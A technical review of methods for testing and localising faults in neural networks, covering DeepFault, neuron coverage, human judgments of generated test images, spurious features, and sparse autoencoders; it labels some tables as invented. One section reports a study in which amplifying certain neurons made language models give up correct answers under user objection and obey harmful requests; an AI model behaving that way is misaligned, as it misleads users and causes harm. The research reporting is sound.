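SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is not evidence that it generates useful tests, because its output there included plain black images. DeepFault produced the most failures on CIFAR-10 but also changed the images the most.

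DeepFault's 1% on MNIST is surprising after the 2019 results. Mzoughi and colleagues suggest that its localisation doesn't suit such simple images, but the images may have changed too little. The generated images had an average L2 distance of 0.13 from the originals, compared with about 2 in the 2019 experiments. On CIFAR-10 the distance was 7.85. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, limiting the change in each value to 0.1 would allow a distance of at most 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5, so the tool must have exceeded that limit. Mzoughi and colleagues kept each tool's default settings, and a mismatch between those settings and the scale of the pixels could explain both results. For example, DeepFault's CIFAR-10 limit of 25.5 would have no effect on a scale of 0 to 1.

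The study measures diversity by how much the size of the change varies between images. This is a poor measure of whether the failures differ, because a tool that drew the same line across every digit would score well if it varied the line's brightness.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

One approach, older than DeepFault's, is to activate as many neurons as possible. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. It resembles code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. The 10,000 MNIST test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so much of the networks' behaviour seemed to be untested.

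Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising coverage leads to better tests. To the objectives of two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, they added a term that rewards even activation across a layer. By varying the term's weight, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks that classify digits, classify CIFAR-10 photographs or steer a car. They correlated coverage with three properties of the suites, using four activation thresholds, and counted a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong.

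| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| More misclassifications | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| More natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Answers spread more evenly over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

One experiment shows how coverage can distort a test suite. The researchers started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as 8s. Images of 8s activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to make the images look more like an 8 to the network.

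The attacks succeeded 65% of the time without the coverage term, 53% when it had a weight of 1 and 35% when it had a weight of 100,000. This drop doesn't show that coverage itself makes tests worse at finding errors, because adding any second objective to an attack usually lowers its success rate. An experimenter could separate the two effects by replacing the coverage term with an equally demanding but irrelevant one, such as a term that rewards matching a random pattern of activations.

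The evidence that originally favoured coverage also has a problem. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search used to produce the tests. Adversarial examples exist almost everywhere in the space that the coverage measures divide up, while natural images are sparse. The same objection applies to DeepFault, which was not compared with a standard attack. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan et al., 2023) adds that a measure can respond to adversarial inputs without indicating how well a set of natural inputs detects faults.

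Newer coverage measures also have problems. Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023, replaces the threshold with the variances and covariances of the neurons' activations. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower the NLC score. If two inputs give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs that give 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger suite still contains both original tests. NLC's developers avoid this by ignoring any input that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the score is 100 if the large activations come first and 62.5 if they come last. In experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%.

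Kim and colleagues reject the assumption that a suite of adversarial examples should have higher coverage than an ordinary test set. In conventional software, one test that exposes a bug usually executes less code than a large suite of passing tests. Coverage can show that part of a network is untested, but not whether a particular failing input is worth keeping.

### What people see in the generated images

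Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge the images directly. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels the network is supposed to use. A crudely edited picture of a dog can be valid without being realistic. An input can also stay valid when its correct label changes, as when a 5 turns into a clear 6.

They ran five tools on three datasets, starting from a single class in each (5 for the digit datasets and "pizza" for ImageNet). Each tool produced 100 failing inputs for MNIST, 100 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 20 for ImageNet. Two of the 220 assessors judged each image, and the researchers discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity. In the table, "valid" is the share of the remaining images that the assessors accepted, and "label kept" is the share of valid images that still showed the original class.

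| Tool | What it changes | MNIST valid | MNIST label kept | SVHN valid | SVHN label kept | ImageNet valid | ImageNet label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | Input to a generative model | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
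| DeepJanus | Curves that draw the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

The two pixel-level tools kept the label more often than the generative ones on MNIST. This is encouraging for DeepFault, although the study didn't include it. A generative tool can gradually turn a 5 into a 6 through a series of natural-looking digits, and at some point the network will change its answer from 5 to 6. If the digit really has become a 6 by then, the tool counts a correct answer as a failure.

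Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validity checks, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, on the classifier's training data, and reject images that it reconstructs badly. Their results matched human judgments 78% of the time on average. But on ImageNet, both checks accepted every image, and on MNIST, both accepted all 19 images that people judged invalid. The MNIST images they did reject, mostly because the backgrounds weren't fully black, were all ones that people had accepted, so a rejection by either check isn't a safe reason to discard an image without looking at it.

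*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) updated this work with 364 assessors and newer generators. It compared variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. The same search for all three repeatedly altered the numbers from which the generator makes an image, kept the versions closest to a misclassification, and stopped at the first failure. The table follows 100 starting images per task through to the useful failures, using the larger of two initial step sizes and the best generator for each task.

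| Task | Generator | Correctly classified at the start | Misclassified after the search | Valid | Original label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GAN | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| SVHN | GAN | 84 | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The search almost always found a misclassification, but on SVHN only 15 of the 83 were confirmed errors on valid images. The percentages in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Maryam and colleagues count images with disputed validity in the total, while Riccio and Tonella leave them out. Better generators help on photographs, but a tester still can't trust the starting label.

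### Building an error from a neuron's description

An engineer can find out what a neuron responds to and add it to an image instead of following gradients. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes neurons by logical formulas over concepts that people have marked in images, such as "water AND NOT blue". The method marks the areas of the images where a neuron is most active and searches for a formula that picks out nearly the same areas, scoring each formula by the Jaccard index of the two sets of areas.

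Suppose a neuron is highly active on 100 pixels, water covers 200, and 60 are in both groups. The score for "water" is 60 / (100 + 200 − 60) = 0.25. Excluding blue water removes 90 water pixels, but only five of these are active. The formula "water AND NOT blue" therefore covers 110 pixels, 55 of them active, and its score rises to 55 / (100 + 110 − 55) = 0.35.

Some formulas show that a neuron responds to unrelated concepts, or to a concept that merely tends to accompany a class. In those cases, Mu and Andreas could predictably change the network's answer by pasting a picture of one of those concepts into a photograph. They found the neurons in a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs of places, but some of the edited images also fooled three other designs trained on the same photographs, so the cause of those errors is probably the training data rather than one network's badly trained neuron.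 The same approach worked on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

A pasted object is much easier to understand than a pattern of pixel changes, though it may still look out of place. These examples show that the method can work, but not how often it does. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, criticise the formulas that describe neurons for covering only a neuron's highest activations, and extend the method to several ranges of activation. A hit spectrum with a threshold of zero also counts weak activations, so a neuron might get a high suspiciousness score for responses that its formula doesn't describe. An engineer should check the formula against the failing inputs before using it to build new ones.

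### Showing the network the misleading feature alone

A spurious feature helps a network predict the class of its training examples but isn't part of that class. Suppose most training photographs of hummingbirds also contain a bird feeder. The network may learn to predict "hummingbird" whenever a photograph contains a feeder, and measuring its accuracy on similar photographs won't reveal the mistake.

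In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used principal component analysis to look for spurious features in ImageNet classifiers. This method finds the combinations of neuron activations that vary most across a set of images. They visualised these components so that people could recognise what each responds to, then tested a suspected feature by showing the network images that contained the feature but not the class. They found that the harmful features alone could make the network predict the class.

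This kind of test is very strong because the correct label is not in doubt. In the example, a photograph of an empty feeder contains no hummingbird, so nobody has to decide whether a small change has altered the label. Such photographs are also common, and the engineer can learn from the error which images to add to the training data. Neuhaus and colleagues collected images like these in a dataset called Spurious ImageNet, which can test any ImageNet classifier. Their correction, SpuFix, reduces a network's dependence on the features already found, and it needs no new labels or retraining. However, the method needs a feature that people can recognise, and many untidy-digit errors may not have one.

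### Steering an image generator

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents DETECT, a tool that combines gradients with recognisable changes to images. DETECT uses StyleGAN, an image generator with internal settings, called channels, that often control one visible property each, such as the presence of glasses or the shape of the eyebrows. DETECT follows the classifier's logit for one class (the score before conversion to a probability) rather than its hidden neurons.

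Suppose a classifier decides whether a person is wearing glasses and answers yes when its logit is above zero. For one generated face, the logit is 2.4. DETECT proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates how strongly each channel affects the logit, by a gradient or by trying a small change. If raising an eyebrow channel by 0.1 lowers the logit to 2.1, the channel's sensitivity is (2.1 − 2.4) / 0.1 = −3.
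2. It keeps the channels with the largest sensitivities, ignoring the sign.
3. It changes each of these by a visible amount in the direction that lowers the logit, and notes the channels that move it by more than a set threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the new eyebrows lower the logit to 0.4, the change of 2 is large enough.
4. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, judges whether the change matters to the task. New eyebrows don't affect whether the person wears glasses, so DETECT marks that feature as spurious.
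5. If the feature does matter, DETECT adjusts the size of the change to find images near the point where the classifier's answer switches. The vision-language model then labels these images again.

The eyebrow example counts as a robustness failure, although the classifier still gives the right answer at 0.4, so it may be a useful warning but isn't a misclassification. A single logit can also be misleading when there are several classes, because adding 2 to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparing the two highest logits would avoid this.

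StyleGAN doesn't separate properties perfectly, so changing the eyebrow channel may also alter the shading around the eyes. DETECT ignores small side effects and treats a feature as relevant if changing it clearly changes something that matters to the task. The vision-language model can make mistakes too, so a person should still check its labels.

Chen and colleagues report that DETECT found decision boundaries better than a leading test generator, and robustness failures better than a leading method for locating spurious features. Fully fine-tuned convolutional networks tended to depend on local details, while weakly supervised transformers (another network design) depended more on the surroundings. The two groups differ in both design and training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences is responsible.

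An engineer could adapt the first step to suspicious neurons by replacing the logit with their average activation:

```
DETECT:   sensitivity = change in class logit / change in channel
Adapted:  sensitivity = change in average activation of
                        suspicious neurons / change in channel
```

The program would then search for visible properties that activate those neurons, for example thicker strokes or a closed loop. Changes large enough to see could also activate ReLU neurons whose gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues didn't test this version. It would need the same control as DeepFault, with random neurons in place of the suspicious ones.

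### Retraining on generated inputs

There is only weak evidence that adding failing inputs to the training set helps. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which Yan and colleagues retrained networks on inputs from DeepHunter. The measures of network quality didn't improve in line with coverage, and DeepHunter was less effective than PGD.

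Retraining on DeepFault's images would probably make a network more resistant to similar pixel changes, but Eniser and colleagues didn't test whether it would also reduce natural errors. A network can learn to ignore a particular faint pattern without getting better at reading untidy 4s. The general retraining methods that You and colleagues compared corrected some natural errors, but that doesn't show that retraining on generated inputs would.

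Wrong labels could even make the network worse. Suppose an engineer adds 1,000 failing house numbers from SINVAD to the training set and gives each the label of its starting image. At the rates Riccio and Tonella found, about 900 would be valid, and only about 80 of those would have the right label. Most of the rest would train the network to give wrong answers.

A fair test gives three copies of the same trained network the same number of extra training steps. One copy trains on only the original data, one on that data plus the generated inputs, and one on that data plus PGD images with the same perturbation limit. The experimenter then compares their errors on natural images not used in the ranking or the retraining. Suppose the copy trained with generated inputs corrects 60 of the errors made by the copy trained on only the original data, but makes 40 new ones. It makes 20 fewer errors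 overall, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40) = 10, so the improvement could just about be chance. Repeating the retraining with different random seeds would show whether the improvement is reliable.

### Deciding which inputs to keep

The order of the checks matters, since people's time costs more than computing time. An engineer can go through them like this:

1. **Reproduce the failure.** Save the image in the format the system will receive, load it again and rerun the network. Saving rounds the pixel values, which can undo very small changes. Confirm that the network classifies the starting image correctly.
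2. **Remove duplicates.** *DiffGAN* (2024) describes a simple method that computes a hash, a short code derived from an image's bytes, and drops images with the same code. This catches only exact copies, since changing one pixel slightly gives a different code. For near-duplicates, group the failures by original class and wrong answer, then compare the changes as well as the finished images. Two different 4s with the same pattern added to them are almost the same test. Keep one or two from each group.
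3. **Have people label the images.** Show each image to at least two people without telling them the original label or the network's answer, and let them answer "none of these". Include some easy images to catch careless answers, and some unaltered ones to see how often people disagree anyway. Keep an image only if the assessors agree on the original label. The evaluation in *DiffGAN* accepted an image as valid if two of three experts did, but validity alone doesn't confirm the label. If there are too many images, label a random sample. If 80 of 100 sampled images pass, the share in the whole set is probably between 72% and 88%, but the unchecked images still can't go into a training set safely.
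4. **Ask whether the input could occur.** Try to name a cause, such as glare, a thick pen or an unusual background, and look for a natural image with the same property. Without one, keep the input for security tests and don't count it in an estimate of everyday reliability.
5. **Compare it with known failures.** If the test set already contains many open-topped 9s that the network reads as 4s, another one adds little.
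6. **Test the explanation.** Remove the suspected feature and check that the network recovers, then add it to other images and check that they fail. If neither works, the explanation is probably wrong, even if the failure is real.
7. **Set some inputs aside before retraining.** Keep all the versions of one starting image on the same side of the split. Otherwise the retrained network will face near-copies of its training images, and the result will look better than it is.

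## What the location of suspicious neurons says about the network

A ranking gives each suspicious neuron's location in the network as well as its score. If most of these neurons were in one part of the network, an engineer could retrain only that part, and a researcher might learn which stage of processing goes wrong. But the ranking method itself can also produce such a cluster.

### Which layers the suspicious neurons were in

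MNIST_3 has eight hidden layers of 20 neurons each. With k = 10, Eniser and colleagues found most of its suspicious neurons in layers 4 to 8, whichever formula they used. The suspicious neurons of the other two MNIST networks were also mostly in the deeper layers. In CIFAR_3, with k = 50, most of the suspicious neurons were in early layers when they used the D* formula, but not when they used Tarantula.

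Depth seemed to matter for the synthesised inputs too. Exciting the neurons chosen by Tarantula caused the most errors on CIFAR_3, while exciting those chosen by D* caused no more errors than exciting random ones. Eniser and colleagues explain that early layers turn pixels into simple features, while deeper layers extract more meaningful ones and so have more influence on the final decision.

This is plausible for the synthesised errors, although a neuron can have a lot of influence without being faulty. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) casts doubt on the claim that deeper neurons have more influence. In all three image classifiers tested, switching off single neurons did more damage in early layers than in later ones. Layer width may explain part of this in the CIFAR-10 network, whose layers widen from 64 channels to 512,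 so that one early channel is a larger share of its layer. Still, a neuron that does little damage when switched off can cause many errors when an altered image excites it.

The random control partly guards against a depth effect, because Eniser and colleagues chose random neurons with a spread over the layers similar to that of the suspicious ones. This works for the MNIST networks, where the formulas selected neurons at similar depths. But for CIFAR_3, Tarantula and D* selected neurons at different depths, and the paper reports only one set of random results, so the random neurons can't match both.

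### Why deep layers could fill the list anyway

Layers 4 to 8 contain 100 of the 160 hidden neurons in MNIST_3, or 62.5%. If ten neurons were drawn at random, most would come from those layers about 70% of the time. Finding a bare majority of the suspicious neurons there is therefore no sign that they tend to be in deeper layers.

Layer size matters even more in CIFAR_3. It has 1,250,858 parameters, the same number as a standard example network from the Keras software library, which has four convolutional layers with 192 channels in total, followed by one fully connected layer of 512 neurons. If each channel counts as one neuron, the last hidden layer contains 73% of the total, and 50 neurons chosen at random would include about 36 from it. D*'s choice of early layers is therefore the result that needs explaining, and it may be due to D*'s tendency to favour neurons that are active on nearly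 every image.

DeepFault's tie-breaking rule also pushes the list towards the output. Suppose three neurons in MNIST_3 have the highest scores and 16 others, two in each layer, tie for the remaining seven places. A random choice would put an average of 4.4 of those seven in layers 4 to 8. DeepFault picks from the deepest layers first, so it puts all seven there. Eniser and colleagues justify the rule by saying that deeper neurons learn more meaningful representations, but the layer distribution is poor evidence for that idea because the rule itself favours deeper layers.

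Neurons also become more selective with depth. Morcos and colleagues measured this with an index:

```
selectivity = (highest class average - average over the other classes)
            / (highest class average + average over the other classes)
```

A neuron with an average activation of 3.0 on 4s and 1.0 on the other digits has a selectivity of 2/4 = 0.5. Selectivity is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, selectivity rose from early layers to late ones.

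Selective neurons can get high suspiciousness scores just because they reflect the network's answer, as the output neurons would. Leaving out the output neurons doesn't solve this problem in the layers just before them, where a neuron that normally responds only to 4s will also be active on 9s that the network misclassifies as 4s. An engineer can check for this by comparing the neuron's activity on real 4s and on the misclassified 9s. If it is as active on the real 4s, it probably just reflects the answer "4".

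The networks are also very small, and what happens in layers of 20 neurons may not happen in modern image classifiers. The ArchRepair results for larger networks don't show a consistent pattern. The top ten neurons were all in the last block of ResNet-18, but none were in the last block of ResNet-50.

### Correcting for layer size and activity

Suppose that eight of the ten suspicious neurons in MNIST_3 are in layers 4 to 8. Tarantula favours neurons that are seldom active on passing images, so the engineer divides the neurons into two groups by that measure. **The numbers in this table are invented.**

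| Active on passing images | Neurons in layers 1–3 | Neurons in layers 4–8 | Suspicious in layers 1–3 | Suspicious in layers 4–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 10 | 50 | 1 | 8 |
| 20% or more | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 100 | 2 | 8 |

After correcting only for layer size, suspicious neurons still appear more common in the deeper layers. They make up 8% of the neurons there (8/100) and 3.3% in the early layers (2/60), a ratio of 2.4.

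Correcting for activity means calculating how many of the ten suspicious neurons would be in the deeper layers if only activity mattered. Nine of the ten are seldom active, and 50 of the 60 seldom-active neurons are in the deeper layers. The tenth is in the more active group, where 50 of the 100 neurons are in the deeper layers. The expected number is therefore 9 × 50/60 + 1 × 50/100 = 8.0, which equals the number observed, so depth explains nothing here beyond what activity explains. By chance alone, the count would usually be between 7 and 9.

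Shuffling the failure labels can also correct for size, activity and ties at once. The engineer keeps the recorded activations for the 9s but randomly chooses which of them to call failing, in the same number as the real failures. The engineer then runs the whole ranking, including the rule for ties, on these false labels, which gives a top ten unrelated to the errors. Repeating this a thousand times shows how many deep neurons the method selects regardless of the errors. Shuffling doesn't correct for neurons that merely encode the network's answer, so the comparison with real 4s is still necessary.

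### Neurons that rise together

Eniser and colleagues also checked whether an image that excites the most suspicious neuron excites the next ones on the list. These are the percentages of increases on the MNIST networks when DeepFault targeted only the top neuron:

| Formula | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 98% | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Ochiai | 100% | 96% | 97% | 90% |
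| D* | 95% | 96% | 97% | 84% |

The CIFAR-10 networks gave similar results for Tarantula and Ochiai, but for D* the rate fell from 81% for the ten targeted neurons to 61% for the top 20 and 15% for the top 50.

Whether two neurons rise together depends on the angle between their gradients. In the two-neuron network from the earlier worked example, n1 has the gradient (2, −1) and n2 has the gradient (1, 1). The cosine of the angle is (2 × 1 − 1 × 1) / (√5 × √2) = 0.32. A step of length 0.1 along n1's gradient raises n2 by 0.045, while a step of the same length along n2's own gradient would raise it by 0.141. If the cosine were 1, the two increases would be equal, and if it were negative, n2 would fall. The percentages in the table count increases of any size, so even quite weakly aligned gradients can produce them.

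Ten suspicious neurons may respond to image changes in only one or two directions. That would weaken the case for blaming the top-ranked neuron in particular, since those ranked near it would respond to much the same change.

However, the shared direction may have nothing to do with errors. Brightening all the strokes of a digit probably raises the activations of many neurons, including some at the bottom of the ranking. Eniser and colleagues don't report how often those neurons' activations rose. If they rose as often as those of the suspicious neurons, the result would describe the network in general.

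### How much a single neuron matters

If neurons share directions, a network may not depend much on any one of them. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) summarizes the ablation results of Morcos and colleagues as showing that most neurons have little impact on accuracy.

Morcos and colleagues tested whether dependence on single neurons predicts how well a network handles new images. They trained some networks on correct labels and others on partly shuffled ones, which a network can only memorise. They switched off more and more neurons in random order. Accuracy on the training images fell faster in the networks that had memorised labels.

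The same relationship appeared among networks trained on correct labels. Of 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, the five that did best on new images were more resistant to ablation than the five that did worst. In a separate set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the correlation between resistance to ablation and test accuracy was 0.914.

The better a network generalises, the less an engineer should expect to find one neuron whose removal changes much. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so removing any neuron is more likely to have an effect. That effect doesn't imply that a memorising network keeps each error in one neuron.

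They also tested whether more selective neurons are more important. On MNIST, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. A neuron that responds clearly to one digit can therefore look important but matter very little. Hit spectra may mislead in the same way, because they also rank neurons by what activates them rather than by what depends on them.

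*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that single ablations also have a limit, because they remove a neuron from a network that was trained with it. The paper also describes a later study in which removing several neurons together suggested that selectivity was mildly helpful. Redundancy between neurons explains why this result differed from that of single ablations, and it is also the reason for methods such as Neuron Shapley. The replacement value matters too. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing channels at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, so it is useful to try both.

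### Neurons with several meanings

Blame becomes ambiguous when one neuron responds to unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Suppose a neuron in a digit classifier responds both to an open loop at the top of a 9 and to a curved tail at the bottom. The test set has 1,000 images of 9s, of which the network misclassifies 34, and no image has both properties. **These numbers are also invented.**

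| What is present | Images | Misclassified | Barinel | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Curved tail | 450 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Either one (neuron active) | 500 | 30 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The open loop is strongly associated with errors and the curved tail with correct answers. The neuron's score combines both associations, so it could rank below neurons that are less closely related to the errors. An engineer who found the neuron would still not know which of its two responses was responsible for the errors. Switching it off might correct some of the 25 open-loop errors, but would also remove the response to the tail, which may help the network recognise hundreds of other 9s.

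Conversely, several neurons may jointly detect open loops while each also has other functions. Then no neuron is dedicated to open loops, and a list of individual neurons cannot describe the problem well.

### Hallucination neurons in language models

In much larger networks, some researchers report that errors do have a small location. Gao and colleagues use the name H-Neurons for the neurons that their logistic regression associated with false answers in six language models. (Their printed formula for the training labels swaps true and false answers, so a programmer who copied it would select the wrong neurons.)

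The selected neurons made up between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand of each model's total. In Gemma 3 4B, the share was 0.10 per thousand, or about 35 of 348,160 neurons. But the L1 penalty keeps few neurons even when thousands carry the same signal, so a short list is not evidence that only a few neurons are involved in the errors.

Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed misleading text, gave up a correct answer when a user objected, or obeyed a harmful request. All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor rose, and the effect was stronger in the three smaller models. One exception was Gemma 3 4B, which gave in to users' objections more often at first and then less often.

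Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, even when that makes the model less accurate. That makes it hard to call the neurons faulty, since a useful assistant has to comply with most requests. The researchers accept that suppressing or amplifying them isn't enough to control hallucination, because the model also has to remain helpful.

The neurons also seem to form in the first stage of training, on predicting text. Classifiers trained on the finished models could still detect false answers in the versions from before instruction tuning, the later stage that trains a model to follow requests. In most of the models, instruction tuning changed the selected neurons less than others. Similar retraining might therefore leave them largely unchanged.

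Cavus and colleagues repeated the intervention with a control that Gao and colleagues' scaling experiments lacked. They switched off the selected neurons in one run and random neurons from the same layers in another, and measured how many questions each model answered correctly. MedGemma is a medical version of Gemma.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons doubled |
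|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, general trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% | 49.0% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% | 46.7% |

Switching off the "hallucination" neurons made both models slightly less accurate, whereas a repair would make them more accurate. Cavus and colleagues call the effect statistically significant and say that random neurons don't reproduce it, but their significance test compares the altered model with the unchanged one, not with a model whose random neurons were switched off. On Gemma, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and switching off random neurons lowered it by 1.4, which leaves only one point specific to the selected neurons.

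The selected neurons also varied with the type of question. In Gemma, the lists for general trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, while the lists for biomedical questions and questions typed into a search engine shared none. Yet a classifier trained on one set of questions worked to some extent on the others, with ROC-AUCs between 0.63 and 0.87 (0.5 is chance). The signal must therefore be available in many neurons, and each list is one sample of them.

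Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested a wider range of errors on five models with three to eight billion weights. Their six kinds of task included legal questions, moral judgments and finding security flaws in code. The average ROC-AUC was 0.783 when training and testing used the same kind of task, and 0.563 when they used different kinds. They conclude that hallucination has no single neural signature.

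The two studies differ mainly in how similar their tasks were. Cavus and colleagues used three sets of factual questions, and the average ROC-AUC fell only from 0.83 to 0.73 between sets. Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a wrong label for the tone of a financial news sentence. A model may well have some neurons associated with failures of factual memory, but these results are strong evidence that no small group of neurons accounts for its errors in general.

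### Blaming learned features instead of neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns to reproduce the activations of one layer. It is meant to separate the meanings that neurons mix together. Its hidden layer is usually much wider than the layer it copies, but only a few hidden units may be active at once. Ideally, each hidden unit, called a feature, responds to one recognisable thing. In the digit example, an SAE might learn one feature for the open loop and another for the curved tail, and their scores would be 0.97 and 0.24 instead of a single 0.64.

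Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool that ranks such features by their connection with errors. One example is a network that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business and science. At the layer they studied, the network represents each token (a word or part of a word) by 768 activations. Their SAE has 6,144 features, eight of which are active for any one token.

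For each feature, the tool finds the articles that activate it and computes the share that the network misclassifies. This is the Barinel formula, with features in place of neurons. A user can also rank features by one type of mistake, such as science articles that the network labels as business.

Like Barinel, the ranking therefore tends to overrate features that are rarely active, and an SAE makes this worse because it has so many features. Suppose the network misclassifies 10% of articles and each feature is active on three articles, with no connection to the errors. The chance that all three are misclassified is 0.1³, or one in 1,000, so about six of the 6,144 features would get a perfect score by chance. Requiring a feature to be active on at least, say, 30 articles would remove these. Long articles are a separate problem. A feature counts as active on an article if it is active on just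 one token, so long articles activate more features than short ones.

Five doctoral students tried the tool in a pilot study. They found the rankings helpful, and some noticed features with high error rates where the network's confusion seemed reasonable. The tool showed only short excerpts, so the students couldn't tell whether the network or the article's label was wrong. Some doubted the SAE's quality because some features had no clear meaning.

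Similar doubts apply to image classifiers. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE on the last stage of a network that identifies aircraft. Several features matched recognisable aircraft parts. Sharma then suppressed selected features, and separately blurred patches of the image, to see how the class scores changed. These tests go beyond a ranking, but some features still had several meanings, which is the problem SAEs are supposed to solve.

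Even a feature with one meaning is easy to misread. People usually interpret a feature by looking at the part of the image where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that this part often isn't what activates the feature, because the networks they studied mix information from the whole image. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also required eyes and a nose. If that feature ranked high among features linked to errors, an engineer might collect more photographs of open mouths and miss the real cause.

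An SAE also reproduces the activations imperfectly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which adds the missing part back:

```
original activations = SAE reconstruction + error term
```

If a neuron's activation is 5.0 and the sparse autoencoder reconstructs it as 4.2, the error term is 0.8. Adding this term to the reconstruction leaves the network's answers unchanged. But part of a misclassification's cause may lie in the error term, and that part can't be attributed to any feature. To check, an engineer can leave the term out and rerun the failing inputs. If many of the answers change, the features don't fully account for the network's errors.

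Some researchers look for circuits, groups of connected units that together produce a behaviour. Unlike DeepFault's list, a circuit can show how units in different layers influence each other. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds circuits from SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 239,616 neurons of the kind discussed here. For each example, it compares two versions of the input and finds between 10,700 and 31,100 features that differ enough to be candidates for the circuit. A program still has to select among them, so switching from neurons to features doesn't by itself make the explanation short.

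*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) questions whether researchers need to switch from neurons to new kinds of features. It argues that circuits made of neurons can also be sparse, and that researchers who propose new features should compare them with neurons, which recent work has often not done. It also notes that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

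For a single misclassified image, finding the part of the image responsible may be more useful than finding suspicious neurons. *EXP-CAM* (2025) reduces an image to a small region that preserves the network's answer and its confidence. Its examples include a wooden toilet seat that a network classified as a paint brush. This can show an engineer what caused the error without attributing it to any internal unit, but it doesn't help in deciding which weights to change.

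None of these experiments ranks neurons and SAE features on the same misclassifications. An engineer could rank both on half of the failures, then damp the top ten of each on the other half, adjusting the damping so that both change the layer's activations by the same total amount. Whichever corrects more errors for the same number of lost correct answers would be better for locating the source of errors. The SAE should be trained without the images used to test the damping, and the test should be repeated with several SAEs, since a different training run may produce different features.
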